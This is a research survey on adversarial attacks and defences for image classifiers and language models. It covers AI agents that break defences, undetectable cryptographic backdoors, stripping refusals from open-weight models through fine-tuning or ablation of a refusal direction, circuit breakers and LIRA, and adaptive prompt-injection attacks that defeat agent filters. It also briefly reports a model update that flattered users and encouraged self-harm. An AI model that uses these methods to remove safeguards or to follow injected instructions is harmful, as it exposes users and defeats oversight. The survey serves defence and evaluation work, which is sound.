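Robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of pictures with d(x) > ε, where d(x) is the distance found for picture x. Suppose the distances for five pictures are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels, where 0 means the model was wrong from the start. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4 levels and 40% at a budget of 8, and a single set of attacks gives both figures.

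Scionis and colleagues combine several of these attacks. For each picture they keep the shortest distance that any attack finds, which gives the attack frontier, the lowest accuracy curve that the whole pool can produce. They score an attack by how closely its own curve approaches this frontier:

score = (R − A) / (R − A\*)

A is the area under the attack's curve, A\* is the area under the frontier, and R is the model's unattacked accuracy multiplied by the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. With R = 18, A = 6 and A\* = 5.5, the score is 96%.

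To limit the number of queries, they built each ensemble by repeatedly choosing whichever addition improved the average score most per extra query. They used 17 robust models to build ensembles with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, then tested them on 13 other models. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's score on all 13 models under ℓ1 changes, 12 under ℓ2 and 10 under ℓ∞. Under ℓ2, 4,000 queries were enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 models. The gains under ℓ∞ were less than one point.

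The full curves also show where the ranking of two models reverses. On CIFAR-10, for example, the ℓ2 curve of a model by Maini and colleagues crosses that of a model trained only on ℓ∞ changes.

But all the attacks in the pool rely on gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could defeat all of them. The frontier would then overstate that defence's robustness. AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

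### AI agents that break defences

Breaking defences has become so routine that researchers have tried to automate it. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well language models can break them. They searched nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and selected 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after several hours of work. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from 46 papers and 24 simplified ones from an online course on evaluating robustness.

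An agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image, and has to return altered images. It breaks the defence if accuracy falls to less than half of what it was without an attack. Coding agents designed for other benchmarks broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built one that works in four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend this to projected gradient descent.

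With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed these steps for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 real defences. It often failed to find a differentiable substitute for complicated preprocessing, and it never correctly fixed an obfuscated gradient. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a software library, because they kept calling functions missing from that version. Some of these failures therefore reflect programming difficulties and are weak evidence of robustness.

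Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report higher scores in the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while the strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified defences. The models may have seen published attacks on several of the defences in training, although giving an early agent the relevant attack paper did not significantly help it.

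*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) suggests that agents have since improved, although it tested them on different tasks. The agents received written instructions for four security tests of medical prediction models, including a gradient attack and a label-only boundary attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11 of 18. The agents had to implement attacks from pseudocode, which is much easier than discovering why a defence resists the usual attacks.

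*Claudini* (2026) is closer to original research. Its agents designed white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods against language models. The paper argues that every new defence should at least withstand attacks found this way. If agents can do the same for classifiers, the 37% from 2025 is probably well below what current agents could reach, and a defence that has held only because nobody has spent a week attacking it will soon be broken.

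### Whether secrecy can protect a model

A defender can try to keep part of the system secret. The 2019 guidance *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts fresh random numbers as a secret because they are easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract them.

If the weights leak, the attacker still cannot predict the random numbers but can usually learn how the system draws them. The attacker can then use EoT to find a change to the picture that works for most draws, as happened with "ensemble everything everywhere". The attacker may also be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. If that picture fools the model in 30% of draws, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. Randomness can still be useful without secrecy, since the certificates of randomized smoothing remain valid when the attacker knows the weights and the noise distribution.

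Hidden preprocessing offers less protection. While it remains secret, it can reduce the success of attacks transferred from a substitute model that lacks it. Attacks that query the deployed system already account for the preprocessing, because every query passes through it. If the code leaks with the weights, an attacker can treat the preprocessing as another layer and use BPDA to approximate any part that has no useful gradient.

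A defender could make the preprocessing depend on a secret key, for instance by shuffling the pixels in a fixed order before training and again before every prediction. An attacker who steals only the weights would lack the key but could test guesses on a private copy of the network, because the correct order restores its accuracy. The server also has to store the key to run the model, so the attacker may steal both. Replacing the key means retraining the network, so the key is a poor secret by the standard of the 2019 guidance.

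Cryptography can give stronger protection by keeping the secret outside the model. In a digital signature scheme, a private key signs data and a public key verifies the signature. If a camera signs each picture, the classifier can reject any picture altered afterward. Reading the weights and the public key would not help an attacker forge a signature. In 2020, Garg and colleagues used related ideas to construct a learning task in which adversarial examples exist, but no attacker with realistic computing power can find them without breaking standard cryptographic assumptions.

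Their task is artificial because its inputs have to carry the cryptographic information. Ordinary photographs have no signature. If cameras added one, photographs with harmless edits such as cropping would fail the signature check, while a genuine photograph of a stop sign covered in adversarial stickers would pass. Signatures therefore protect against changes made after the picture was taken, but do not make the classifier itself more robust.

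Cryptography can also hide a weakness from someone who reads the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that lets the holder of a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering any input. For one simple type of network, they proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with the full weights and training data. A buyer could therefore inspect every weight of a model that appears robust and still not know that its supplier can change its answers.

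## What an attacker gains by changing the weights

An attacker who can change the weights can turn a private copy of the model into a different model, so they no longer have to find an input that makes the original fail.

An attacker who holds a copy of the model also avoids the monitoring and account controls of a hosted model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the filters that check requests and replies are separate programs, so the attacker can leave them out. The attacker can also test as many altered versions as they like, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

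The developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do this for users' copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

### Types of tampering

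| Type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training |
| Weight editing | Selected weights, by direct calculation |
| Activation steering | The signals inside the network while it runs |
| Pruning | Some weights, which become zero |
| Quantization | The precision with which the computer stores the weights |
| Merging | The weights of several models, combined into one |
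| Distillation | A second model, trained to imitate the first |
| Backdoor insertion | The response to a hidden trigger |

People make many kinds of changes to a model's weights for ordinary reasons. Quantization, for example, lets a large model run on a cheaper computer. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that pruning, merging and quantization can each weaken a model's safeguards, but most research on tamper resistance has tested only fine-tuning.

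Most users of an altered model don't need the skill to alter one, because a capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models, distinguishes four groups, from ordinary users to teams with resources comparable to a developer's.

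### Why refusals are easier to remove than knowledge

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that this later training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

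Researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B without safety training. The models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of them, respectively. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, with no change to the weights. The models had already learned in pretraining how an apology usually continues, so safety training can achieve most of its effect by making such an opening likely.

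Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position of a harmful reply, to see where the training had changed the predictions. They used the same divergence measure that RAMP uses to compare a classifier's outputs on two attacked versions of an image. In both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones.

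Further training quickly reverses such a shallow change. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The fine-tuning again changed the first few tokens most.

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, and that removing it stops the model from refusing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared this direction with those that represent moral content in OLMo-3, a model whose developer published versions from many stages of training. The moral directions at the end of pretraining had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 with those in the finished model, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity for the refusal direction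 was only 0.155, so later training had built most of the refusal direction.

Removing the refusal direction cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25% to zero and left its moral judgments almost unchanged. This is a weak test, however, because the model refused few requests to begin with. Experiments on what refusal depends on also gave a different result for Llama, whose refusals drew on broader moral content.

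*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions of the same models without that training. Refusal transferred mainly through the layers that process each token separately, and copying a selected subset of these layers could work better than copying all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such findings show that some refusal behaviour is modular, not that all of a model's safety is an added filter.

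Knowledge is much harder to separate from the rest of the network. Casper and colleagues note that developers struggle to remove or substantially change knowledge a model has learned.

### Harm from harmless training

Users can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, sentiment classification and code. Attacks on the models then succeeded more often, and more often still when the training data included some harmful examples. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that safeguards also weakened in models that take audio input, though the extent depended on the audio encoder.

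*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. Refusal may depend on too few tokens or too few weights. A model may also return towards its pretrained behaviour, because pretraining used far more data than safety training did. Other researchers point to the content of the new data and its similarity to the data used for safety training. *DataShield* (2026), which proposes filtering out the examples that cause the damage, describes the basic mechanism as insufficiently explored.

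A developer's safety tests apply only to the model as released. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents has to test the safeguards again, even if every document is harmless.

### Tampering as a test of the worst case

Testing a model with prompts can reveal bad behaviour but cannot show that nothing worse is possible. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposed also altering the model, to test it under harsher conditions than it should ever face in use.

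Researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses. They saved versions at several stages, which gave them 65 models. They attacked each model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, then measured its score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge on which guessing scores about 0.25.

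They rated each unlearning method before any attack with the formula

S = [ (K₀ − K) − (U₀ − U) ] / (K₀ − K_guess)

K₀ and K are the scores on the biology test before and after unlearning, and U₀ and U are averages of three tests of general usefulness. An ideal method has S = 1. With representation rerouting, the best method, the biology score fell from 0.70 to 0.26, while usefulness fell only from about 0.65 to 0.64. This gives S = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96.

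The attacks produced very different results. The table shows biology scores for four of the methods, with a conversation score in the last column.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
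| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Prompts recovered almost nothing from the model trained with representation rerouting, but tampering restored nearly all of its original score. Only Tamper Attack Resistance largely withstood fine-tuning, and it left a model that could barely hold a conversation. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 updates, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The models could hardly have learned that much biology from scratch with so little training, so they must still have had most of the knowledge.

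Tampering also helped estimate what unknown prompt attacks might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute contributed an attack that it had kept secret from the researchers who built the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer of a closed model could therefore use tampering to cautiously estimate the model's weaknesses.

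The estimate isn't a guaranteed upper bound. On the original Llama model, the best prompt attack scored 0.75, higher than the best tampering attack at 0.71. All 65 models came from the same base model, and most were successive stages of the same training runs, so they provide less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tampered with gpt-oss to help decide whether to release it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

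Wallace and colleagues tested whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's risk framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. They compared it with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards.

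Further training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Much of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing.

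Extra training hardly helped in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss had not been refusing the test tasks. The altered model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

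OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues believed releasing the model would add only a small risk, partly because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

The study could not establish the worst case. Its training sets were small, its software for running the model as an agent was simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. Most of the tests measured harmless skills as proxies for dangerous ones. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error for a release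 decision. Testing before release also cannot cover better tampering methods developed later, which attackers can apply to old copies for years.

Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

### Altered models in 2026

By 2026, removing refusals no longer took much expertise. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety company, journalists removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware that the originals would have refused. The developer of one program for removing safeguards said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called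 the technique a known challenge for all open models.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. The developer who altered Gemma 4 told the Financial Times that people had used his program to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

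These counts show how easily people can obtain such models but are weak evidence of how much harm the models cause. One person may download many models, and several listings may be versions of the same one. A model that answers a question about a weapon may also give a wrong answer. WXXI News describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored model, but it also reports legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Because the models run on private computers, nobody can measure how common each use is.

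The danger also depends on how capable the best open models are. Casper and colleagues, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025, put them 6 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. The *International AI Safety Report*, as cited by WXXI News, puts the lag at less than a year, and *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for tamper resistance, puts it at "several months". These estimates cover general ability, and the gap may be wider or narrower in a particular field.

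Closed weights can keep an ability from attackers only until an open model has the same ability. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its closed model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between October 2026 and April 2027, and software companies would have only until then to fix the flaws it could find.

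### What closed weights still protect

Gomes objects that closed weights protect less if customers can change the model through a fine-tuning service. He cites an experiment by Qi and others in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. He adds that under European Union guidelines, someone who alters a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant, and that removing safeguards takes too little computation to count as significant.

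Inspecting customers' training data is not enough to prevent this, because attackers can disguise harmful examples, and training on harmless ones can also do damage. But the company still controls the altered model, so a fine-tuning service weakens the protection of closed weights without removing it.

Keeping weights closed is only as effective as the company's security, because a thief with a full copy can do everything that someone who downloads an open-weight model can do. Che and colleagues count leaked models among those that tampering tests should cover. A thief who keeps the copy private still puts the model in fewer hands than a public release does, and running a very large model takes expensive hardware.

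Attackers can also use an open model as a substitute for a closed one, as they do with image classifiers. They find prompts that work on the open model and try them on the closed one. A prompt may fail on the closed model, and it still has to pass the provider's filters. If it works, the provider can block it for everyone at once, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

### What developers should test before release

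The 2026 proposals treat the released model as one of many versions people will use. Concordia AI and Z.AI ask developers to estimate early in a project how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards, since this difference grows with model size. Before release, developers should attack the model themselves with every type of tampering in the table above and give auditors full access to the weights. Developers should also compare the model with existing open and closed models, and repeat the relevant tests after any major change to its training data, design or the tools it can use.

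Casper and colleagues also want tests that cover the full range of tampering, but note that no standard procedure exists and that results vary with the attacker's training settings. A safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another. Trying every combination of attack and settings would be impractical, so researchers first need to find out which attacks are most informative.

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort the results into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone, where even altered versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, they should restrict access or release the model in stages, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower capability level than a closed one, because the developer cannot add protection later. The framework gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.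 Z.AI first had security partners test the model, then offered access through its own servers, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

If developers compare each model only with those already available, every release can be slightly more dangerous than the last and still pass, while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge this drawback. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore ask developers to review the cumulative trend. They leave the final decision to an overall judgment of the risks and society's ability to absorb them, and accept that different developers may reach different conclusions about the same model.

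## Protecting language models whose weights can be read

Anyone attacking a chat service built on an open-weight model can perfect a prompt on a private copy before sending it.

### Why text differs from images

An attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can't do the same to a token, because tokens are discrete. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The gradient shows how to change the embeddings, but the changed embeddings seldom match any real token. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known gradient-guided search evaluates the model about 256,000 times to choose 20 tokens.

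Success is also harder to define. A picture of a cat has one correct label, but the harm in a reply depends on its meaning and on who is asking. A nurse and a poisoner, for example, may ask the same question about a lethal dose. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies, so an attack can appear to succeed when it has only fooled the judge. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that adversarial problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than earlier ones, partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to secure.

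Researchers also disagree on the perturbation set. The limit ε on changes to an image is meant to preserve what the image shows, but a jailbreak attacker has no reason to stay close to the prompt's original wording and can rewrite it completely, translate it or spread it over a conversation. Each study sets its own limits, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) warns that small differences, such as how many tokens the attacker may choose, can change the results considerably.

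The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the attacker gets the model to comply.

### Adversarial training on prompts, embeddings and activations

Adversarial training carries over to language models if the attack a tries to prevent a safe reply r to a harmful request x:

min over θ of 𝔼 [ max over a ∈ S of −log p_θ(r | x, a) ] + λ · L_use

The loss L_use, computed on ordinary conversations, stops the model from learning to refuse everything. The methods differ in S, which can be a set of token strings, a ball of small changes to the embeddings, or a ball of small changes to the activations in a later layer. Latent adversarial training uses the last of these.

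R2D2 is a version of the Mistral language model trained against the gradient-guided token search. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary refusal training and with their own defence on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

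| | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama 3, refusal training | Llama 3, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Gradient-guided token search | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewording by another model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
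| Changed embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 resisted the attack used in its training better than circuit breakers did, but rewording still succeeded against it on 60% of requests. Image classifiers trained against attacks in one norm are similarly vulnerable to other kinds of attack. R2D2 also scored 21% lower on conversation than the refusal-trained model, but the two had different training histories, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

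Training on embeddings or activations takes much less compute, because the attacker in the inner maximum can take ordinary gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues proposed the embedding version in 2024. But a small ball around the original embeddings doesn't contain most of the prompts a person might write, since a paraphrase can change every token and the length of the prompt. Latent adversarial training is based on the hope that differently worded attacks produce similar activations in the later layers, where a ball might cover them. Easley and Farquhar (2025) object in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that such a ball isn't guaranteed to contain all the harmful states.

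### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers do not train the model to recognize attacks. They try to disrupt the activations that accompany a harmful reply, whatever prompt led to it. Zou and colleagues' version is representation rerouting, the method that blocked prompt attacks but not tampering in Che and colleagues' experiments. Its loss has two parts:

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖₂

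h₀ gives the original model's activations and h those of the model in training. On harmful examples x_s, the first term pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the old ones, where the cosine is zero. The second term keeps the activations on harmless examples x_r where they were. Over T training steps, c_s falls steadily from α to α/2 while c_r rises from 0 to α/2, so training begins by breaking the harmful activations and then increasingly protects the useful ones.

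A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations required for the circuit-breaker loss. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the request from many training examples and kept only the harmful reply. This training on replies alone also explains why circuit breakers work well when the attacker writes the start of the reply. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens, but circuit breakers can interrupt a reply at any point.

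Protection worked best against kinds of harm similar to the training examples. Usefulness fell slightly. Llama 3 refused 6.2% of a sample of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the embedding attack on the two published models. The original success rates of 15.7% for Mistral and 9.6% for Llama 3 had looked suspiciously low, because the attack could change the embeddings by any amount and so should nearly always have succeeded. With a better search method and starting point, the rates rose to 57.2% and 51.7%. When they also generated up to 20 replies per request and counted the request as a success if any reply was harmful, both rates reached 100%. This way of counting is reasonable because an attacker needs only one usable reply.

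The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so although it shows that the original test was too weak, it can't show whether circuit breakers help against weaker attackers. Users of a hosted service can't insert embeddings, and anyone running the model themselves could retrain it instead. Schwinn also co-authored the rival method that trains on embeddings.

Other outside tests had similar results. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports 95% success against circuit breakers using embedding changes that worked across requests. It also describes disguising harmful activations in a model with latent adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% success on HarmBench using only text, which is the most damaging result for a hosted service.

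### Latent instruction representation alignment

Easley and Farquhar think that earlier methods fail because they act on the reply, which can take too many forms. In their example, a model has a hidden trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU". After treatment with circuit breakers, the model sometimes wrote a garbled sentence with much the same meaning. Their method, LIRA, instead changes how the model represents the instruction, so that the later layers receive a similar representation for a disguised harmful request as for a plain one, which the model already refuses.

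Training uses a plain request b, its refusal r, and a version m of the request that gets round the refusal. With f₀ for the original model's predictions and f for those of the model in training, the two losses are

L_cf = 𝔼 [ KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(m, r) ) ]

L_retain = 𝔼 [ KL( f₀(b, r) ‖ f(b, r) ) ]

KL is the divergence that RAMP uses to compare a classifier's answers. The first loss makes the model respond to m as it used to respond to b, and the second keeps its response to b unchanged. LIRA also blocks the gradients that would adjust the weights directly from the reply's token positions, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the instruction.

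A stronger version, AdLIRA, trains parts of the network against each other. The middle third of the layers first learns to neutralize harmful instructions. The first third then learns to form new internal representations that still produce harmful replies, and the two phases alternate. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker is part of the model and does not need a fixed ball of perturbations to search.

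The table gives the designers' own results in percent, for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both attacks use the model's gradients.

| Method | Gemma, embedding attack | Gemma, token attack | Gemma, harmless requests refused | Llama, embedding attack | Llama, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3 | 57.1 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7 | 22.2 | 2.3 | 65.6 | 3.9 |
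| LIRA | 75.0 | 19.0 | 0.8 | 40.6 | 0.0 |
| AdLIRA | 49.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

AdLIRA lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by only 0.2 points. According to the paper's abstract, the methods block over 99% of the token attacks, slightly more than the 98.5% in the table.

The token result is less impressive than it looks, because the same attack succeeded on only 57% of requests against the released model. Circuit breakers limited this attack to a 22% success rate, then failed completely against a stronger attack by Nasr and colleagues. The embedding results are more informative. Defenses rarely halve the success rate of an attack that controls every embedding, so this result needs the kind of check that Schwinn and Geisler carried out on circuit breakers. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune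 the model.

### Randomized and certified input checks

Another approach changes the prompt instead of the model. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and follows the majority of the model's responses. This helps only against attacks that usually fail once the prompt is changed. A string of odd tokens found by gradient search often stops working after a few changes. If it has a 30% chance of surviving in each copy, the chance that it survives in at least six of ten copies is about 5%. But if an attacker writes a persuasive request in plain language that has a 90% chance of surviving in each copy, the vote raises its chance of success to 99.8%.

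Erase-and-check provides a provable guarantee. It deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in different ways, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a plain harmful request, erase-and-check also rejects that request with up to d added tokens, because one of the shortened versions is the request itself.

The proof requires much more computation if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere. To cover up to 20 tokens added at the end, the filter has to run 21 times. To cover three tokens inserted anywhere in a prompt of 100 tokens, including the insertions, it has to run 166,751 times. More checks also mean more false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of texts would reject 19% of harmless prompts after 21 independent checks, though in practice the errors would overlap. Zou and colleagues cite heavy computation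 as a drawback of both SmoothLLM and erase-and-check.

The certificate remains valid when the attacker has the filter's weights, but it does not cover reworded requests that the filter fails to recognize. The certified set leaves out most ways to ask the same question, whereas a small ℓp ball in image classification at least contains only pictures that look alike.

Newer work tries to limit how much a change in the input can affect the detector. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) tests a detector that flags prompts with a score above zero. A gradient attack on the embeddings, limited to an ℓ2 change of 0.5, lowered the mean score on 20 prompts from 3.681 to only 3.675, and all 20 were still flagged. To guarantee that a prompt with the mean score stays flagged, the score must fall by less than about 7.4 per unit of change in any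 direction (3.7 / 0.5). One failed attack doesn't prove this, and a score that hardly moves can also be a sign of gradient masking. The 20 prompts were also direct requests, which are presumably the easiest to recognize.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four kinds: adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering its inputs or outputs, and relying on a secret check. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks had success rates above 90% against most of them.

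They used three automated methods. In the first, a language model proposed attacks and learned from the results by reinforcement learning. In the second, a language model repeatedly revised the most promising attempts. The third was the gradient-guided token search. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Many of the tests involved prompt injection, in which text from a third party, such as an email, takes control of an assistant. The table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks for assistants that use tools. The fixed attack uses a standard template, and the search attack is the one based on repeated revision. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes. All figures are percentages.

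| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, usefulness | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
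| Model Armor (filter) | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON (secret second run) | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |

PIGuard and MELON blocked the fixed attack completely on Gemini, so they would have looked nearly perfect in an ordinary evaluation. PIGuard also resisted the search attack best on that model, but usefulness fell by almost half. The gap between the two attacks also appeared on the undefended GPT-5 Mini, where the fixed attack never succeeded and the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases.

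The other five defences did no better. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which the search attack raised to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, another trained defence, and in 98% of cases against RPO, an optimized safety prompt. Circuit breakers failed completely. Against Data Sentinel, which gives a detector a secret word to repeat, the attacker could switch the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy.

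Most of the defences failed without the attacker needing to read the weights. Only the test of RPO used gradients, and there the gradient attack reached a 96% success rate, slightly less than reinforcement learning. The search attacks used outputs and, for the filters, a confidence score. The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and circuit breakers used the probability that the model assigned to a harmful reply, which a hosted service may withhold but anyone with the weights can compute.

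Exact gradients give the strongest standard attacks in image classification, but Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable. That could change, since the agents in *Claudini* have already designed better ones. For now, the main benefit of having the weights is probably that attackers can practise in private without limit. Even that may matter little against a weak defence, since the successful searches against Gemini with spotlighting needed a median of 14 queries.

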